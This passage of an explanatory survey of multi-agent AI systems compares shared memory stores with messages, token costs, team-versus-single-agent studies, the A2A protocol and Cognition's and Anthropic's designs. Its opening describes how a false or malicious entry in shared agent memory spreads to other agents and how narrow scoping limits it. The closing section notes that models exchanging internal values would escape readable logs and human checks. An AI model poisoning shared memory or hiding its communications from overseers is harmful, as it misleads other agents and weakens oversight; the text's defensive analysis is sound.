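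A false message to one agent spreads only if that agent passes it on, but a false entry in a shared store can reach every agent that is allowed to read it and searches for the subject. These can include agents the writer has no information about and agents that start after the writer's container is gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites research in which malicious content spread more readily through shared memory than among agents with separate memories.

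A false entry can also appear to gain support if an agent reads it and writes it back in other words, because a later reader then finds two memories that agree. To see how much this matters, Li, Wang and colleagues stopped the six agents from reading the store. With Claude Opus 5, claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, while false claims stayed at about 0.5. Reading the store had therefore led the agents to repeat each other far more often, but almost all the errors came from the original sources. The repetition could still distort the result of a rule that counts how many agents support a claim, but the researchers didn't test this.

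A store does make errors easier to correct. An operator can fix one entry for all future readers, whereas a false message may remain in the notes of every agent that received it. With complete provenance, the operator could also find the memories that other agents derived from the false entry. But in the experiment, agents using Qwen3.5 never recorded that a claim came from the store. Correcting an entry also doesn't remove the false version from the contexts of agents that have already read it, or undo what they did because of it.

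Operators can limit the damage from a false memory by giving each memory the narrowest scope the work allows. In ArgusFleet's set-up, a false memory should reach at most six agents if it has fleet scope, but could reach all 24 if the whole customer account can read it.

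## What messages between agents cost in tokens, time and lost information

Agents without a shared store have to get what they need from messages. One process can pass a 500-token report, about 2,000 bytes, to another in microseconds. But a language model that receives the report also has to process it as tokens, which costs money, takes time and uses up space in the context. Every agent that receives the report has to process it separately. Most of IsolateGPT's extra time also came from its models.

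### Five agents and four rounds

Suppose five agents work on a problem for four rounds, and each writes a 500-token report per round. If every agent reads the other four reports, the agents receive 5 × 4 × 500 = 10,000 tokens of reports per round, or 40,000 over all four rounds.

If the reports go to a hub that contains a model, the hub reads five reports (2,500 tokens) in each round and sends each agent a 200-token brief (1,000 tokens in total). Four rounds deliver 14,000 tokens, about a third as many as without the hub. With ten agents, the totals are 180,000 tokens without the hub and 28,000 with it.

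The hub saves tokens by leaving out information. Each agent gets a 200-token brief instead of the 2,000 tokens in the other agents' reports. The hub has to identify any figure in one report that another agent needs and include it in that agent's brief. It also writes 4,000 extra tokens, and the agents have to wait for its briefs in every round.

Both totals count each delivery once, but the harness sends the whole context to the model at every step. The model therefore processes a first-round report again in the second, third and fourth rounds. With one step per round, the 40,000 delivered tokens become 100,000 processed tokens, and the hub's 14,000 become 35,000. Agents that use tools take many steps per round, so both figures rise further.

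Model services usually charge less for input they have recently processed and stored in a cache. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) therefore calculates costs from four token counts, each with its own price: new input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, and output. Two runs that use a similar total number of tokens can differ several-fold in cost.

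Text that agents re-read can make up most of the tokens they process, as it did for the coding teams in *When Agents Coordinate* (2026). Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that a single customer service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Token totals from different studies are comparable only if the studies count re-read text the same way.

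Agents also use tokens to decide who does what. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), groups that organised themselves used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as the team grew.

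In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), runs with a single agent used about 121,000 tokens on average, nearly twice as many as runs with several agents, but the tasks were different, so the figures don't show that a team would use fewer tokens on the same task. One group of single-agent tasks needed 244,000 tokens per run. The team runs took longest, at 203 seconds on average.

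### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams and single agents on the same tasks, with the same tools and instructions. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best models. There were four kinds of team:

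- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** every agent can write to every other, and they debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also write to each other.

A team and a single agent had the same maximum number of steps in total, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives average scores in percent:

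| Task | One agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
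| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the merger's effect on operations. The orchestrator needs only their conclusions. A single agent had to go through the same sources one after another and didn't analyze them deeply enough.

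Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third did necessary work, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages used up steps that the team needed for the task. With a larger budget, the team might have lost less.

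The next table shows averages for each structure across all six benchmarks:

| | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Coordination overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The overhead is the extra turns taken compared with a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. For example, a centralised team took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues also describe these percentages as extra tokens, but they match the turn counts, and turns vary in length. Three of the four structures solved about as many tasks as one agent but took roughly four to six times as many turns.

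Kim and colleagues estimated the error factors from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams had an error factor of 17.2, but they failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents (63.0% compared with 53.4%). In a statistical model of what determines success, the error factor had no measurable effect on its own.

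Kim and colleagues based their classification of errors on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Kim and colleagues found that coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, had a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communication.

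The same count includes a result in favour of messages. Kim and colleagues recorded how often agents failed to use a fact that had already come up, and the rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. An agent with everything in one context can still overlook something, and an orchestrator that collects the results has another chance to notice it.

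### When a team is worth having

Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb, derived from these results, is that a team helps if a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts if it solves more. For software repairs and command-line work, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each team's and each single agent's score is based on only 20 tasks, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The statistical support for the rule also weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for the relationship between results from the same benchmark.

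Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a model playing the customer. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that could use the database, and an adviser on company policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six small models, under a limit on the tokens each system could write.

The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the validity checks and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

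Poor communication between the agents may explain part of this. Only the database agent received descriptions of the database tools, so the orchestrator had to order changes without information about what the tools required. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of these orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't repeat the full experiment with it. Their result is evidence against this particular team of agents, and a team with better messages might have done better.

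### The fields of an A2A message

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard for messages between agents from different developers. Google published it in April 2025, and its maintainers finalized version 1.0 in March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The agent that asks for work is the client, and the one that does it is the server. The client doesn't need access to the server's tools, memory or model.

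A server first publishes an agent card, a file that lists its abilities, addresses and login method. The client then sends a message. If the job is simple, the server can reply with another message. Otherwise it creates a task, whose status the client can follow, and delivers the output as an artifact, such as a document.

Suppose a purchasing agent wants to spend 30 from the shared budget and sends its request to the budget's owner as an A2A message:

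| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `messageId` | `msg-91` | identifies the message; the sender creates it |
| `role` | `ROLE_USER` | marks the sender as the client, even if it is an agent and not a person |
| `parts` | `{"data": {"account": "supplies", "amount": 30}}` | holds the contents, in one or more parts |
| `contextId` | `ctx-19` | groups messages and tasks that belong together |
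| `taskId` | empty | names the task that the message continues, if there is one |
| `referenceTaskIds` | empty | names other tasks that the message refers to |
| `metadata` | empty | holds additional data |
| `extensions` | empty | lists any additions to the standard that the message uses |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows the parts of a message to contain text, files or structured data. Every message must have at least one part, according to *a2a-protocol-types 0.4.1*, a Rust library. In Google Cloud's reference, the server is responsible for the context identifier and decides whether to create a task, while the client can include a context or task identifier if it already has one.

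A program can reject a message that lacks a required field or has a value of the wrong type. The Go library *a2a* (2026) has named errors for these faults, as well as for unsupported versions and kinds of content. But its data part can hold any value. A2A would accept the word "thirty" as the amount, so the developers of the two agents have to agree on what the part should contain and write their own check. IsolateGPT was stricter because each function had its own format. If the purchasing agent puts its request in a text part, the budget's owner needs a model to interpret it.

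Most of these fields don't have to use any tokens, because the harness can keep the identifiers and give the model only the contents. If it copies the whole message into the context, the model processes every identifier and bracket again at each step.

### Versions, retries and tracing

Two agents in one program can pass each other an object without a published format. Once the agents run separately, their developers take on several new tasks, especially if different teams maintain the agents.

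In version 0.3 of A2A, each part of a message had a field called `kind` that named its type. Version 1.0 removed `kind`, and the name of the field that holds the content now indicates the type. It also renamed the status `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. A program written for the old version can't read the new messages without changes. Clients have to state their version with every request, and servers treat a request without one as version 0.3. A server can support both versions while its clients upgrade.

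Developers also depend on library updates. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months after the standard did. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* reports that the Java library took six months, seven pre-releases and 17 contributors. Field names can also differ between documents. Google Cloud's reference calls the `parts` field `content`, so a program that expects one name would miss the contents under the other. A team that controls all its agents can avoid much of this work by defining its own small format and updating every agent at once.

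A server that creates a task must send the task before any status updates. Version 0.3 tolerated messages in the wrong order, but the Python library for version 1.0 rejects them at runtime. If a model wrote the faulty message, the harness can return the error and ask for a correction, which requires another model call.

**Retries and duplicates.** Suppose the budget stands at 100. Its owner approves a purchase of 30 and stores 70, but the reply gets lost, so the purchasing agent's harness sends the request again. If the owner treats it as a new request, it subtracts another 30 and stores 40, although the agent has made only one purchase.

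The owner can prevent this by saving each `messageId` with its reply. When the same message arrives again, the owner repeats the saved reply and doesn't change the budget. Clix, a service that accepts A2A messages, handles retries this way. This works only if the retry has the same identifier, so the harness should resend the original message. If the harness asks the model to try again, the model may write a new message with a new identifier, or even a different amount.

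Duplicates can also occur when the receiver is working correctly. Ghumare explains that an A2A server sending task notifications must try to deliver each one at least once and may deliver it more than once. A receiver that starts a new job whenever it learns that a task is finished could start the same job twice.

Ghumare writes that a client's request normally stays open until the task ends or the server needs something from the client. That suits a five-second job but not a twenty-minute one, because the connection may time out. One published copy of the specification requires an immediate response instead, so developers should set explicitly whether the request waits. After an immediate response, the client can check the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or have the server notify it. The server should store its tasks in a database, because the default in-memory store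 is lost when the program restarts.

To trace a fault in a job that passes through several agents, a developer may have to combine separate logs from the agents and the tools behind them. Ghumare recommends labelling every log entry with the `taskId` and `contextId` so that developers can put the entries together. The combined log shows which messages the agents exchanged, but a fault may also come from something a message left out. To find such a fault, a developer has to compare the sender's context with what the receiver got.

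### Cognition's case for sharing the full context

A format can protect a message in transit, but it can't add a fact that the sender left out. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 that such omissions are hard to avoid and that most developers should therefore not build multi-agent systems.

Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* summarises Cognition's main example, in which one agent makes the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another makes the bird. The first might draw a world in the style of Super Mario, and the second a photorealistic bird. Each agent has done its job well, but the two parts don't match.

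According to Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, giving both agents the original request wouldn't be enough. In a real project, the user has usually said more since then, and the agent that divided up the work has used tools and learned things. Any of these details could change how an agent should interpret its part. Cognition therefore recommended sharing each agent's full trace, which, according to *Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), includes the code files the agent examined, the questions it asked and the answers it received.

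Even sharing full traces can fail when agents work at the same time. The agent drawing the bird can't match a style that the other agent hasn't chosen yet. Cognition's second principle is that actions contain implicit decisions, which may conflict even if both agents understood the request.

Sharing traces also uses many tokens. If each of the five agents in the earlier example had a trace of 30,000 tokens, exchanging them all once would deliver 600,000 tokens, 60 times as many as one round of reports. At that volume, one agent with a single context is often simpler.

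Yan, who also wrote Cognition's 2025 post, revised this advice in *Multi-Agents* (April 2026). Yan still recommends that only one agent make changes, but now finds that other agents can help by reviewing its work or giving advice.

Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs per set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. It worked best when it had none of Devin's context. Yan gives two reasons. The reviewer has to work out what the changes do from the code alone, so it may question a decision that Devin accepted because the user asked for it. The reviewer also has a shorter context, which helps because models tend to overlook details in long ones. Devin then uses its own fuller context to decide which of the reported bugs are relevant.

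When a smaller model asks a more capable one for advice, Cognition has it send a copy of its entire context and a broad question, because a smaller model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which facts matter. In Cognition's experience, this worked well when both models were strong, but its own smaller model was not good enough at recognising when it needed help.

Devin can also manage other copies of itself. The managing agents sometimes assumed that the others had information they had never received, and agents shared discoveries with the team only when Cognition's developers specifically arranged it. Cursor deals with the second problem by having each worker report its discoveries in its handoff.

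Yan's account is based on experience with a commercial product and includes no measured comparison of shared and separate contexts. But it limits the original principle to agents that build on each other's decisions, which need to share as much context as possible. An agent that checks those decisions can benefit from having less.

### Anthropic's research team and its files

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published the day after Cognition's 2025 post, describes a successful multi-agent system. A lead agent plans the research and gives parts of it to subagents. Each subagent searches in its own context and returns its findings. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more research, and a final agent adds the citations.

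A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal test than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran one search at a time and failed.

The team had a larger token budget than the single agent. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In a related test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they let the system use enough tokens on a problem. Its result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, who limited teams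 and single agents to the same total number of tokens.

Anthropic's early versions also lost information in messages. The lead agent gave subagents short tasks such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. These longer messages take more tokens to write but avoid duplicate searches.

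For large results, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work as a file and send the lead agent only a reference to it. Suppose a subagent writes a 5,000-token report that another agent needs. If the report goes through the lead agent, the lead agent reads 5,000 tokens and writes them out again, and it may change or omit something while copying. The other agent then reads the copy. With a reference, the lead agent handles perhaps 25 tokens, and the other agent reads the original.

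In the example with five agents, references could also let agents look up details that the hub's briefs leave out. If each brief included references to the other four reports, at 25 tokens each, the four rounds would deliver 16,000 tokens instead of 14,000. If every agent then opened one report per round, the total would be 26,000, still well below 40,000. The saving would disappear if agents opened all four reports every time, but an agent that opened none might miss something the brief didn't hint at.

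The agents need a shared store for these files, so this design combines messages with some shared state. The design avoids lost updates if each file has one author and nobody changes it afterwards. The operator still has to control which agents can read the files, as with MemClaw.

Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The lead agent still waits for the slowest subagent in each group and can't redirect any of them in the meantime, so the rest finish their searches even if the first results show they're looking in the wrong place. Anthropic expects future systems to let agents work without waiting for each other, but warns that this will make it harder to keep their results consistent.

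Anthropic and Cognition disagree less than their titles suggest. Subagents doing web searches only read, so they can't make conflicting changes, and the lead agent can reconcile their findings before anyone acts on them. Anthropic says its design is a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, such as most coding.

### Exchanging internal states instead of text

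When one agent sends another a report, its model turns internal values into words, one token at a time, and the receiving model computes its own internal values from those words. Kim and colleagues suggest that models could instead pass internal values to each other directly. This would save the time and tokens that agents use for writing and reading, and might preserve details that a written summary leaves out. They propose this for future research and didn't test it.

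Two copies of the same model could use each other's internal values most easily, because they represent text the same way. Different models would need a translation between their values. The values would also have to travel between the machines that run the models, but commercial model services generally accept and return only text, images and similar content.

The greater loss would be readable messages. A program can check that a fare is a number or that an amount is within the budget, but it can't check thousands of internal values this way. A person couldn't judge whether to allow the exchange, as IsolateGPT's users do, and a developer looking for a fault couldn't see from the log what one agent had told another. The sender could write a text version for the log, but writing it would take up some of the tokens and time saved, and the text might not match what the receiver got.
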